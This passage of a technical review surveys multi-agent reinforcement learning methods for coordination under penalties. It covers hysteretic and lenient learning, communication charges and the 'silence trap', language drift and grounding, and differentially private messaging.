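Even a table that covers every joint action helps only if the agents have tried those actions and learned their values. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) studied predators that chose the joint action with the highest recorded value. This helped them on a 5 × 5 grid with faster prey but slowed them down on an 8 × 8 grid. The study suggests that choosing actions jointly may help only where a team has already tried them. A penalty that discourages joint attempts therefore weakens this remedy too, because the agents gain less of the experience it needs.

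Wrong value estimates can also lead agents to avoid situations that require coordination. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-step game in which one agent first chooses between a safe branch with a modest reward and a risky branch with a higher one. The risky branch gives its full reward only for a specific joint action. VDN undervalues that branch, so the agent picks the safe one. The team misses the better outcome, but a log of failed joint attempts would be empty.

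### Forgiving bad outcomes

Other remedies keep individual values but make agents learn less from bad results. Lauer and Riedmiller introduced the idea in 2000 with a method that ignores any result that would lower an estimate. Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, is less extreme. As *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains, it raises estimates at a rate α and lowers them at a smaller rate β, because a poor result may only mean that the partner was exploring.

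The effect on the partner threshold is easy to calculate. If the partner joins with a fixed probability q, and only the lone agent pays, the estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. It is above 0 if

q / (1 − q) > (β/α) × |p| / r

When α and β are equal, this is equivalent to the earlier condition. If β is a tenth of α, a penalty of 10 deters hysteretic learners only as much as a penalty of 1 deters ordinary learners. Hysteretic learning therefore has much the same effect as reducing the penalty, though a designer reading the reward function still sees the full amount.

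*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes lenient learning, in which agents ignore most low rewards at first and fewer as they gain experience. In the version that Palmer and colleagues tested, an agent ignores a bad result with probability 1 − e^(−KT). The temperature T falls each time the agent takes that action in that situation, and K sets how strongly T affects this probability. With K = 1, the agent ignores 63% of bad results when T is 1 and about 10% when T is 0.1.

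Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a mathematical basis. They replace the average of the possible values Q with

(1/b) log( average of e^(bQ) )

where a larger b gives more weight to good outcomes. In the penalty game with k = −30 and b = 0.1, this raises the value of action 1 against a random partner from −6.7 to 2.3, while the safe action stays at 0.7. Their own test was a small grid on which agents lost 10 points if one strayed from the best meeting place. Ordinary learners mostly settled on a worse meeting place, and optimistic ones on the best. In a task where two agents balanced a ball on a table, the best optimistic version scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These differences are small next to the variation between runs.

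Zhu and colleagues introduced MaxMax Q-Learning, in which each agent learns as if its partner will choose good actions. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the range of possible next states reflects the partner's options. The agent learns to predict this range, draws a few samples from it and uses the best one to update its estimate of the action's value. The researchers tested the method on two agents that had to enter a target area together, with a penalty at each step when only one was inside. The table shows average returns over eight runs, and values closer to zero are better.

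| Penalty per step | Ordinary independent learning | Hysteretic learning | MaxMax Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −30.9 | −19.1 | −15.7 |
| 0.5 | −60.3 | −50.1 | −18.0 |

At the higher penalty, the ordinary learners scored almost the same in every run because they had all stopped short of the target. Hysteretic learning, which had worked well at the lower penalty, had only limited success. The performance of MaxMax Q-Learning fell only slightly, but the number of samples it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. Very large teams may also be a problem for it.

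### When forgiveness hides danger

All these methods assume that bad results are the partner's fault and will stop once the partner has learned. But bad results may also come from the environment, and those will continue however well the agents coordinate.

Suppose a properly coordinated lift succeeds nine times out of ten, for a reward of 10. The other time, the crate slips and injures someone, for a penalty of 100. The average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robots should leave the crate alone. A learner that ignores all bad results values the lift at 10, and a hysteretic learner with β at a tenth of α values it at 8.8. Both would keep lifting, and more training would not correct them. A lenient learner would eventually find the true average, but only after it stopped ignoring bad results, and many people could be injured before then.

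Palmer and colleagues showed a milder form of this error with two simulated firefighters who each picked up equipment before putting out a fire together. Choosing two explosive devices earned 0.8, while choosing two extinguishers earned 1.0 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.6. Choosing one of each brought a penalty of 1. Hysteretic agents had learned to choose explosives when rewards were predictable, but with these random rewards they chose extinguishers more often because they gave less weight to the times when extinguishers earned nothing. Lenient agents did better, but they had limited success once civilians wandered randomly through the area and blocked their way. The penalty for mismatched equipment disrupted their coordination if they stopped forgiving low rewards too early, but if they stopped later, they had not finished learning after 10,000 episodes.

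The proposed method, NUI-DDQN, is designed to distinguish bad luck from poor coordination. For each type of equipment, an agent keeps a range of total rewards it treats as normal for coordinated episodes. It learns from lower-than-expected results within the range and discards episodes that fall below it. Most runs reached the best joint choice, even with random rewards and civilians. But the method requires knowing which choice each episode represents, and it relies on the worst coordinated result being better than the penalty for failing to coordinate.

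Serious accidents break that second condition. NUI-DDQN keeps an episode only if its total reward is at least as high as both the bottom of the range and the recent average minus one standard deviation. With the slipping crate, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 33, so the agent discards anything below −34. It would discard every episode with an injury and learn only from successful lifts. MaxMax Q-Learning has a related weakness. When the next state could be either an injury or a clean lift, the agent learns from the clean lift, as though it could choose which one happens. Zhu and colleagues developed the method for environments without such randomness, although it also beat the alternatives in a randomised version of one of their games.

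A designer could avoid this by applying forgiveness only to the task reward and estimating injuries from every episode. That works for the slipping crate, where the danger has nothing to do with the partner's inexperience, but not when the injuries come from lone attempts, because counting them in full brings back the threshold that kept beginners from practising. In that case the agents have to fail before they can succeed, and forgiveness only makes them willing to fail. Those failures harm nobody in a simulator, but on real machines they are the accidents that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

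Agents have less need to forgive penalties when they can see what their partner is doing. Palmer and colleagues compared a layout where the firefighters could watch each other choose equipment with one where they chose in separate rooms. Hysteretic agents with little optimism found the best combination in many runs when they could watch each other, but in only two when they could not. An agent that sees its partner commit doesn't have to guess whether the partner will join, so it can keep the full penalty in its estimates and still make the attempt.

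## Charges for sending messages

Radio channels and batteries limit how much a team can communicate, so engineers often subtract a small charge from the reward for each message or symbol. Other researchers use such charges to test whether artificial codes can become as concise as human language. Both groups want agents to communicate concisely, and their experiments measure task success and message counts, not harm. The results are still relevant to safety, because a safety rule that penalises every exchange between agents also discourages them from sending messages before they have developed a shared code.

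### Why speakers fall silent

In the coin-flip game, the players lose nothing when a signal fails, and they eventually find a code. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, by Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, analyses a similar game with penalties for communicating. The speaker sees state 1 or state 2 and can send X, send Y or stay silent. The listener can tune in or ignore the channel, and then guesses the state. Both gain 1 for a right guess and lose 1 for a wrong one. The speaker also loses c for sending, and the listener loses some payoff for tuning in.

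Let s be the probability that the speaker sends something and t the probability that the listener tunes in. When the speaker sends, it chooses X with probability p(1) in state 1 and p(2) in state 2. The listener guesses state 1 with probability q(X) after hearing X and q(Y) after hearing Y. The speaker's expected reward is then

s × [ t × (p(1) − p(2)) × (q(X) − q(Y)) − c ]

(The paper's formulas double the benefit, apparently by mistake.) The first difference measures how differently the speaker signals the two states, and the second how differently the listener reacts to the two signals. With a perfect code, both differences are 1, so a message the listener hears is worth 1. Before a code exists, both are close to 0, and their product is even smaller. In the simulations, the four probabilities started between 0.4 and 0.6 and the listener listened 75% of the time, so even the luckiest pair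 began with messages worth only 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03. Any cost above 0.03 therefore made sending a loss at the start of every run, even though messages in a finished code would have been worth sending at thirty times that cost.

The speaker therefore gets clear evidence that sending is penalized and almost no evidence about which signal to send. It sends less often, and the listener listens less often for the same reason. A code can arise only if the probabilities drift apart by chance. Lőrincz and colleagues argue that the time this takes grows exponentially with the charge, while the agents communicate less and less. In their simulations, agents that learned only from their own rewards found a code less often as the charge rose. Agents that could also see their partner's rewards and plan around them did much better, and some combinations succeeded every time. The problem also disappears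 if one agent keeps a fixed code, because the other then has something to learn.

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, calculated how accurately a listener must interpret signals for a team to earn more by signaling than by staying silent. In their model, the team earns a bonus u whenever the speaker does not signal, so it loses u each time the speaker does. The listener guesses among N equally likely possibilities, and a right guess earns 1. A team that has learned to stay silent earns u + 1/N, so it gains by switching to signals only if the listener's accuracy after a signal exceeds u + 1/N. With four possibilities and a bonus of 0.5, the threshold is 75%. If training raises the listener's accuracy from 25%, the chance level, to 60%, the team would still earn more by staying silent.

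Cope and McBurney also prove that there is no such threshold if the alternative is a speaker that keeps signalling to a listener that guesses at random. Any improvement in accuracy is then worthwhile. A code can therefore develop gradually while agents keep signalling, but once they have learned to be silent, it has to be fairly good from the start. As a remedy, Cope and McBurney studied letting listeners hear useful signals from another source. For example, if forklifts already beep when they reverse, robots can learn to move away from beeps, and a robot that needs space can then copy the sound. In simulations of agents collecting resources, this kind of mimicry emerged and could help them learn to communicate.

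### A speaker and a listener in a maze

In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of discouraging unnecessary messages. A speaker saw a whole maze, including the target that a listener had to reach. Some listeners saw only the three cells in front of them, and others saw nothing. At each step the speaker sent one of five symbols, one of which counted as an empty message. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the listener reached the target within 100 steps. The main maze had two junctions on each route, and the shortest route took nine moves.

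When messages were free, all pairs in this maze learned the task, but the speaker sent a message at every step. The researchers then penalized the speaker by 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each non-empty message. They trained ten pairs with different random seeds for each setting of the learning method and reported results for the best setting. Very few pairs learned to solve the task reliably under a fixed penalty. The speakers sent few messages early in training, which left the listeners little to learn from.

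The size of the charge explains why. A speaker that picks symbols at random sends a non-empty message 80% of the time, or about 80 times in an episode that lasts 100 steps. At 0.05 per message, the charges total about 4, while the largest possible reward is 1. Later rewards and charges count for slightly less in this experiment, so the total is effectively about 2.5. The table compares this speaker with skilled speakers, which need nine messages if the listener sees nothing and two if it sees what is ahead.

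| Penalty per message | Random speaker (80 messages) | Skilled speaker, blind listener (9 messages) | Skilled speaker, sighted listener (2 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

A working code would have produced a net gain in reward at every penalty in the experiment, so the pairs could have learned a better policy than silence. They failed to do so because the charge was highest for speakers that had not learned anything yet. As with the crate-lifting robots, beginners lost reward on practice that would have led to a net gain later.

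To let agents practise first, Kalinowska and colleagues started some pairs without a penalty on messages and raised it in stages, usually after the pair had reached a success rate of 92%, 95% or 97%. These pairs learned about as reliably as pairs that were never penalised for messages, but they sent only slightly fewer messages, even as the penalty rose. Pairs seemed unlikely to change a code once it worked. One plausible reason is that sending fewer messages requires both agents to agree on a new meaning. The speaker could have used the empty message, which carried no penalty, to mean "keep going", but a listener that did not know this meaning might have taken a wrong turn, and the speaker would have lost more than it saved.

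In a third version, messages were free, but the listener had to request them by standing still for one step. This requirement reduced the number of messages more than either kind of penalty did, and it did not make the code harder to learn. In the main maze, listeners that could see ahead asked about 2.06 times per episode, mostly at the two junctions, close to the theoretical minimum of two. Blind listeners asked about 9.76 times, where the minimum is nine. The result held in two other mazes, although in some mazes the listeners took slightly longer routes than with free messages.

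A lost move reduces the reward only once the agents are good enough to find the target, whereas a fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from the start of training. If the listener would not have found the target anyway, standing still makes no difference, and if it does find the target, each lost step reduces the reward by about 1%. But the experiment also changed which agent decides whether to communicate and which one loses by it. Under the penalties, the speaker decided and was penalized, while the listener decided and lost the move when it had to ask. Kalinowska and colleagues attribute the result to time pressure, but their design cannot rule out that the change of roles was as important.

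### Charging for length

A charge can also apply to the length of a message. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained one neural network, the speaker, to identify one of 1,000 items to another, the listener. Some items came up far more often than others, as words do in human languages. People tend to use short words for common things, but the networks used messages close to the maximum length for nearly everything and the longest ones for the most common items. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker was not penalised for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, common items got shorter messages than rare ones.

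According to Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, the earlier penalty made training less stable, and a penalty that starts too early prevents an efficient code. Their own system, also called LazImpa, has a "lazy" speaker, which pays for length, and an "impatient" listener, which has to guess the item after every symbol. Training minimises the following loss:

loss = average guessing error over all symbols + (accuracy⁴⁵ / 10) × message length

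The guessing error (cross-entropy) is large when the listener gives the correct item a low probability. Because the loss averages this error over all symbols, it is lower when the first symbols already identify the item. The second term penalizes length, and the penalty per symbol rises with the pair's accuracy. It is practically zero at 50% accuracy, below 0.001 at 90%, and about 0.06 at 99%. The penalty for a message of 30 symbols is then about 1.9 at 99% accuracy, compared with 0.03 at 90%. The agents can therefore explore long messages with little penalty until they understand each other almost perfectly.

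The average message length fell from 29.6 symbols for ordinary agents to 5.49 with LazImpa, including the symbol that ends each message. This is close to the average word length in the four human languages that Rita and colleagues used for comparison (5.46), though the shortest possible code would average 2.96. To test which symbols the listener used, they replaced single symbols at random and checked whether the listener's answer changed. Only 11% of symbols in the ordinary agents' code affected the answer, so most of the length that LazImpa eliminated was padding.

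With an ordinary listener, messages stayed close to the maximum length even when the speaker was penalized for length. Ordinary pairs put the useful symbols at the end of the message, so shortening it removed information and lowered accuracy. Because the penalty depends on accuracy, it fell too, and the speaker no longer had a reason to be brief. With an impatient listener, the useful symbols moved to the front, where shortening could not remove them. An impatient listener without the length penalty brought messages down to about 20 symbols.

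This result helps explain why the codes in the maze were hard to change. Both experiments introduced the charge only after agents had learned to communicate, and in both, charging the speaker alone changed the code very little. LazImpa succeeded because it also changed what the listener found useful. A designer who wants agents to give up an established communication habit may therefore need to change the incentives for both the speaker and the listener.

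Rita and colleagues analysed only runs in which the pair identified more than 97% of the items. This probably did not distort their comparison much, since they report that all six random seeds succeeded. The filter matters more in the study by Chaabouni and colleagues, who required 99% accuracy. In the settings they reported, an average of only 25 out of 48 runs qualified, even without a charge. Studies that filter runs this way can describe successful codes, but researchers have to count the failed runs to learn how often a charge prevents a code from forming.

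### Gates that learn when to open

Agents in larger teams often have a gate, a small part of the network that decides at each step whether to send a message, instead of a choice between an empty and a non-empty symbol. In IC3Net, a well-known design, the gate is trained on the task reward, with no charge for sending messages. This works when sending a message can hurt the sender, for example by revealing its position to a competitor. In fully cooperative tasks, the reward gives little incentive to close the gate, and Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that the gate stayed open in their tasks.

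Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a charge for each message. They describe the silence trap as a typical failure, in which agents stop communicating at the start of training, before they have learned to write meaningful messages. To prevent this, the researchers applied the charge in only half of the training episodes and told the agents which episodes had it. Agents could then develop their messages in the episodes without the charge and learn to send fewer in the others. This improved results in all the combinations the researchers compared, and in one it was crucial for keeping the agents communicating.

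Their first test shows that too high a charge lowers the scores of the agents that need the messages, not the sender's. One of five agents knew which of 20 actions earned a reward, and the other four had to learn it from that agent. Each agent could earn up to 20 points over 20 steps. Without a charge, the informed agent sent 76 messages per episode and the others earned 17.9 on average. With a charge, it sent 6.5 messages and the others earned 17.1 under one training method, but under another it sent 3.4 and they earned only 12.7. The informed agent did not need the messages and earned almost 20 in every case, so a designer who looked only at its score would not notice the others' loss.

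The paper's summary reports a 75% cut in communication without any loss of performance. That result comes from the best combination in a second test, where ten agents with a very limited view had to gather at a stationary prey. The table shows their success rates for three types of network under one of the two training methods, with the average number of messages in brackets. Agents that could not communicate succeeded 14% of the time.

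| Network | No charge | Charge of 0.001 | Charge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet (averages all messages) | 79% (711) | 50% (89) | 59% (25) |
| TarMAC (weights messages by relevance) | 81% (711) | 83% (182) | 21% (7) |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid (weights each message separately) | 66% (711) | 47% (188) | 38% (44) |

A charge of 0.001 did not lower one network's success but reduced another's by 29 percentage points. The other training method, with a low charge of 0.005, also reduced success for all three networks. A charge that is harmless for one team may therefore harm another, even on the same task.

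In a third test by Vijay and colleagues, agents charged for sending messages sent fewer of them but learned when they mattered. Each agent in a pair knew only the other's destination, which could change along the way. Pairs that communicated at every step needed 14.8 steps on average. Pairs charged for messages sent them 29% of the time and needed 16.4 steps, while pairs that sent messages at random 30% of the time needed 22.2.

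A gate can also follow a fixed rule, so that early failures cannot train it to stay shut. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) let agents exchange messages only when their internal estimates of the situation differed by more than a set amount, and compared this rule with IC3Net's learned gate. Neither method charged agents for sending messages. On a small grid, the learned gate succeeded 88.6% of the time and the best version of the rule 87.4%. On a larger grid, the best version of the rule succeeded 42% of the time and the learned gate 31%. The larger-grid result is modest evidence for the rule, because each method had only five seeds and the 42% comes from the best of four versions.

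### When a charge does no harm

Some teams do as well or better with a charge. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), robots without any charge succeeded 35.2% of the time and used 2,891 bits per episode. One charge represented the resources used in transmission, and another pushed the robots to stay within a budget during training. With both, they succeeded 38.8% of the time and used 800 bits. The gain in success is small, but there is no sign of the silence trap. With success rates this low, it is also unclear how much the messages helped.

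A charge can also reduce performance without interfering with learning. If a message improves the team's result by 0.03 and the charge for sending it is 0.05, the best policy is not to send it. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) describes an experiment in which the speaker needed at least 1.81 bits on average to tell the listener everything the task required. At low charges, the speaker used about 110 bits more than this minimum, which made the messages robust. The excess shrank as the charge per bit rose. At 0.008 per bit and above, the speaker sent less than the minimum and performance dropped. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026), agents trained with 20 random seeds also shared more information and found better joint strategies when the charge for communication was lower.

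A lower score under a charge can thus mean that the agents never found a code, or that they found one but used it less because of the charge. Practice without the charge helps in the first case, but only a lower charge will bring the messages back in the second. Researchers can tell the cases apart by calculating what a good code would score after the charge is subtracted. In the maze, it would have scored higher than silence, so the agents had failed to learn one.

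### Limits instead of charges

A designer who wants to save bandwidth can also set a hard limit on messages. An untrained speaker isn't penalized for sending messages within the limit, so the trap doesn't arise. Limits can still do harm for other reasons.

Canesse and colleagues found that limiting the size of messages can also impair how agents choose actions. Many networks use the same internal description of the situation for choosing actions and for writing messages. Shrinking the messages from 64 numbers to one therefore forces the network to choose its actions from a single number too, and the team does worse even if one number is enough for the message. Canesse and colleagues built a network called SLIM that compresses only the messages and keeps the full description for choosing actions. When they reduced the message size in steps from 64 numbers to one, SLIM's performance fell only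 slightly, while the performance of several older designs collapsed.

One test resembles a safety problem. Cars that could not see each other had to cross a junction, with a large penalty for collisions and a small one for delay. At the highest limit, SLIM succeeded 97.2% of the time in the harder version, compared with 77.0% for CommNet. This was also the task in which SLIM lost some performance under the tightest limits. A team that depends on messages to avoid accidents may therefore be less able to compress them than a team that is only looking for prey.

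When the number of messages is limited, agents also have to choose when to send them. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) studied agents that navigated together and could send only three messages per episode. The researchers marked the steps in failed attempts at which a message would have been critical, and trained the gate on these examples. Early messages were the most valuable, because the receiver could build on them for the rest of the journey. Three well-timed messages increased the similarity between the agents' internal descriptions of the situation by 0.072, almost as much as unlimited communication did (0.078) and more than random timing did (0.020). This greater similarity may not translate directly into better navigation.

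### From economy to safety

The silence trap arises when sending a message is certain to reduce the speaker's reward and any benefit depends on a listener that does not understand the message yet. A safety measure can produce this situation. If a designer penalises all contact between two agents because some of it might be dangerous, untrained speakers will probably fall silent, as they did in the maze. A reviewer who delays every message has an effect closer to that of the lost move, which does beginners little harm. This suggests that delays would damage a new code less than fixed penalties would, but the maze experiment did not test a safety review.

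Most safety penalties apply only to particular messages or actions, so an agent can avoid them by sending something else, whereas an agent penalized for every message can reduce its penalty only by saying less. Experiments that penalize every message therefore probably overstate the risk that a well-targeted safety penalty will silence agents. They also provide little evidence about whether agents can find a safe replacement for a forbidden message.

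Practice without a penalty is also harder to justify for safety, because practice on real machines can do harm. If agents keep their old code after the penalty begins, as they did in the maze, a safety penalty may come too late to remove an unsafe habit. The phased-in message charge preserved performance because the agents hardly changed, which would count as a failure for a safety penalty.

Teams can avoid the trap if their messages have fixed meanings. In *With Whom to Communicate*, Serra-Gómez, Brito and colleagues (2020) trained four simulated drones to decide when to ask each other for their flight plans. The shared reward included a bonus for reaching the goals, a penalty for collisions and a charge for each request. A flight plan is useful the first time a drone receives it, so the drones only had to learn when to ask. They asked selectively and performed as well as drones that constantly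 broadcast their plans.

Even then, a charge meant to save bandwidth can make the drones less safe. A drone that does not ask predicts the other's path from its current speed or an earlier plan, and if the prediction is wrong, its own path may be unsafe. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 100 points and the charge for a request is 0.5. A request is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.5 percentage points, so the drones will learn to accept any smaller added risk. If a designer raises the charge to 2, the drones will accept up to 2 percentage points of added risk for each request they skip, even though the penalty for collisions is unchanged.

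## Restrictions on what messages may contain

A designer can restrict the content of messages without limiting their number, for example by requiring that people can read them or that they reveal no customer data. Whether this harms the team depends first on whether the forbidden content was useful for the task.

### Needed and redundant information

Suppose a warehouse robot sees whether an aisle is clear or blocked and which of two customers a parcel belongs to, with all four combinations equally likely. If it has a symbol for each combination, its messages carry 2 bits. A partner that only has to choose a route needs just the bit about the aisle, so a rule against naming customers doesn't hurt the team's performance. If the partner also loads the delivery vans, it needs both bits, and the same rule removes one of them.

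Let O be what the sender observes, M its message and Y the partner's best action. If the sender knows nothing about Y beyond what it observes, then

I(O; M) = I(Y; M) + I(O; M | Y)

The left side is all the information the message conveys about the observation. The first term on the right is the part that helps the partner choose, and the second is the part that is redundant for this task. For the partner that only chooses a route, both terms are 1 bit. For the partner that also loads vans, the first term is 2 bits and the second is 0.

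Sometimes the part of a message that the receiver needs also reveals the secret. If customer A's parcels are in blocked aisles 90% of the time and customer B's only 10% of the time, the word "blocked" identifies the customer with 90% certainty. Banning names would not hide the customer, and any rule that did would also have to make the warning less precise.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, based a training method on a similar distinction. Their agents send short strings of symbols, and the stated aim is to maximise

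I(C; Y, L, C′) − β I(C; H)

Here C is the message, Y is success at the task, L is the matching concept in human language, C′ stands for the teammates' messages and H is the agent's internal description of what it observes. The weight β sets how heavily retaining detail is penalized. Because the first term is too hard to compute, the researchers replaced it with the sum of three separate amounts, arguing that the sum cannot exceed the original. That is guaranteed only if Y, L and C′ are independent. If all three express the same bit, the sum is 3 bits although the message carries only 1. Such overlap also makes it easier to keep messages readable, because a readable message needs no extra information when the human word for a situation already identifies the right action.

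### Keeping messages readable

Training agents only on task success does not reward them for keeping to human language. A model that starts out writing English may drop English grammar or use words in new senses, which researchers call language drift. One early remedy was to give the sender a second task. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), the sender in a picture-guessing game also had to learn the ordinary names of objects. Many of its symbols became readable, and the pair still learned to communicate perfectly.

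If the speaker has already learned from human text, the designer can penalise it for moving away from what it learned. A common form of this penalty is

r′ = r − β log₂ [ π(m) / π₀(m) ]

where π(m) is the probability that the speaker now sends message m, and π₀(m) is the probability before task training. The average of the logarithm over the speaker's messages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and the penalty is zero, so beginners avoid the charge that silenced speakers in the maze. The penalty grows as the speaker adopts unusual habits. If it always sends a sentence that used to have a probability of 1/1,024, it pays for 10 bits, or 0.5 points when β is 0.05.

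The penalty also applies to speakers whose messages remain readable. Suppose a picture has four true captions, equally likely under π₀, and only one distinguishes it from a similar picture. A speaker that always picks this caption is penalized for 2 bits of drift, even though the caption is in ordinary English.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, avoided this problem by separating writing captions from choosing between them. In their game, a speaker described one of two pictures and a listener had to pick it. They first tested the game on people, using captions that other people had written. On difficult pairs, human listeners picked the right picture 81% of the time when given a random caption of the target, and 97% of the time when a human speaker chose a caption to distinguish it from the other picture. The existing captions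 therefore contained nearly all the information the game required.

The researchers then trained a network to write captions and froze it. It wrote 20 candidate captions for each picture, and a second network learned from the task reward which one to send. This system communicated better with people than the alternatives, which included a drift penalty and a weighted sum of the task and captioning losses. Choosing among readable captions can still produce a private code. For instance, captions that mention a certain character could come to mean the darker picture. This is less likely if the listener is trained on human captions and then frozen, which Lazaridou and colleagues also tested.

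Messages can be fluent even when their words have lost their original meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes a translation game in which agents earned extra reward for sentences that a language model rated as likely. The extra reward reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning, and the agents overused common grammatical words. A general language model may rate "the aisle is clear" and "the aisle is blocked" as about equally likely, so a speaker can swap them without a penalty.

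Restricting language drift does not necessarily reduce task success. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied a model, trained the copy on the task for a while, and then trained the original to imitate samples of the copy's messages. This reduced drift, and the resulting models completed more tasks than models trained with the comparison methods.

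### Grounding and the speed of learning

Agents that start without any language can learn a human one while they learn the task, which researchers call grounding. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, had language models play team games and recorded what they wrote in each situation. They then trained small agents from scratch with the loss

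L = L(task) + λ Σ [ 1 − cos(c, c\*) ]

Here c is the agent's message, a list of 256 numbers, and c\* is a numerical version of what a language model wrote after the same observation and action. The cosine is 1 when c and c\* point in the same direction.

Grounding did not slow these agents down. They did about as well as the best ungrounded method at searching for prey. In a harder game, where three specialists had to find and defuse bombs, they needed fewer steps than every other method after the same amount of training. On a larger map, agents also performed better when they received language examples for more situations.

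But English may be only part of the reason for these results. Li and colleagues point out that their examples came from competent players, so the grounding loss also taught the agents how to act. Earlier studies trained agents to reconstruct observations from messages, without expert examples, and found that task performance fell. Researchers could separate the effect of English from that of the expert examples by replacing each English sentence with a fixed arbitrary code and training on the same expert records.

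Du and colleagues used similar records and also found that grounding helped. When predators could see prey only in their own cell, teams needed 9.1 steps with grounding and 10.9 without it. The next table shows how the number of steps (fewer is better) depended on the weight of the grounding loss, with the other weights fixed.

| Task | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
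| Prey search, own cell visible | 9.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 19.8 |
| Prey search, nearby cells visible | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Bomb disposal | 22.6 | 21.6 | 20.9 | 38.3 |

The middle weight was best in both searches and the highest weight was best in bomb disposal, but these differences are small. Even the full method averaged 8.7 steps in one of the paper's comparisons and 9.1 in another. The teams finished faster than Li and colleagues' agents while sending messages of 32 bits per step instead of 8,192, so most of the larger channel was unnecessary for these tasks.

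In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe what they observed and to interpret such descriptions. These agents performed better and adapted better to new partners than teams that invented their own codes. Because the language described observations, the improvement is less likely to have come from messages that conveyed expert moves.

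The main opposing result concerns single language models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies training that rewards only correct final answers and leaves the written reasoning unconstrained. It measures drift as the divergence between human text and the model's output, reasoning and answer together, and proves that any limit on drift also limits the expected reward. Loosening the limit always allows a higher reward.

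The proof does not determine the size of the loss, which can be tiny. For example, human text might be evenly split between the two possible answers to a question. A model would then need 0.74 bits of drift in its answers to be right 90% of the time, 2.33 bits for 99% and 3.98 bits for 99.9%. Each tighter limit on drift reduces reward, but going from 3.98 to 2.33 bits reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point. All the drift in this example comes from answering correctly, not from strange wording. A rule that restricts only the wording of messages, and leaves agents free to choose their actions, need not reduce reward in this way.

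Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model gives right answers after reasoning that would lead people to wrong ones, its words must have changed meaning. This is a serious concern for problems people cannot solve, but a robot reporting a blocked aisle can say everything necessary in English. Sullivan and Koller also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. In their own experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn behaviour they could not already produce.

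The evidence on both sides is compatible, because human language can spare beginners from having to develop their own code but may restrict skilled agents whose task requires distinctions that human text does not make. The experiments give little reason to expect grounding to slow learning in small teams with ordinary tasks.

These studies provide less evidence about safety, because none of them tested whether a person reading the messages could spot a dangerous plan. Li and colleagues translated each message by finding the recorded sentence whose vector was closest to it, so the translation always looks like sensible English. Their agents achieved a cosine similarity of about 0.8. At that similarity, the component of the message perpendicular to the sentence vector is 0.6 times as long as the full message vector. The listening agent receives this component, but a person reading the translation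 never sees it.

Readable codes can help agents work with unfamiliar partners, but not always. Li and colleagues paired two trained agents with a language model. In the harder prey search, teams with grounded codes needed 15.5 steps, compared with 17.5 for a team with an ungrounded code. In bomb disposal, the grounded teams were slower, taking 23.2 steps compared with 20.3, although results varied widely between episodes.

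### Noise that protects secrets

A privacy rule has a different aim: it limits what anyone can learn from a message, however cleverly they analyse it. The usual standard is differential privacy. If D and D′ are two versions of an agent's data that differ in one entry, then for any set S of possible messages

Pr[message in S, given D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[message in S, given D′] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget. A small budget means the agent would have sent nearly the same messages if the entry had been different, so the messages reveal little about that entry. The guarantee can fail by at most the small probability δ.

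*DPMAC* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a game in which each agent holds a secret bit and everyone must guess the total. Before reporting its bit, an agent replaces it with a coin flip with probability p = 2/(e^ε + 1). If the listeners know p, they can correct for the coin flips. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 teammates hold a 1 and ε is 1. On average, about 64 of the 100 will report a 1. The listener subtracts the 27 that coin flips alone would produce and divides the result by 1 − p, or 0.46, to get about 80.

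The correction is right on average, and Zhao and colleagues score the game on averages, but a single guess can be far off. The table shows how much information a report still conveys if both values of the bit are equally likely. It also shows the typical error (one standard deviation) when a listener estimates the total for 100 teammates.

| Privacy budget ε | Chance that a report is true | Bits per report | Typical error in the total |
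|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.00002 | 1,000 |

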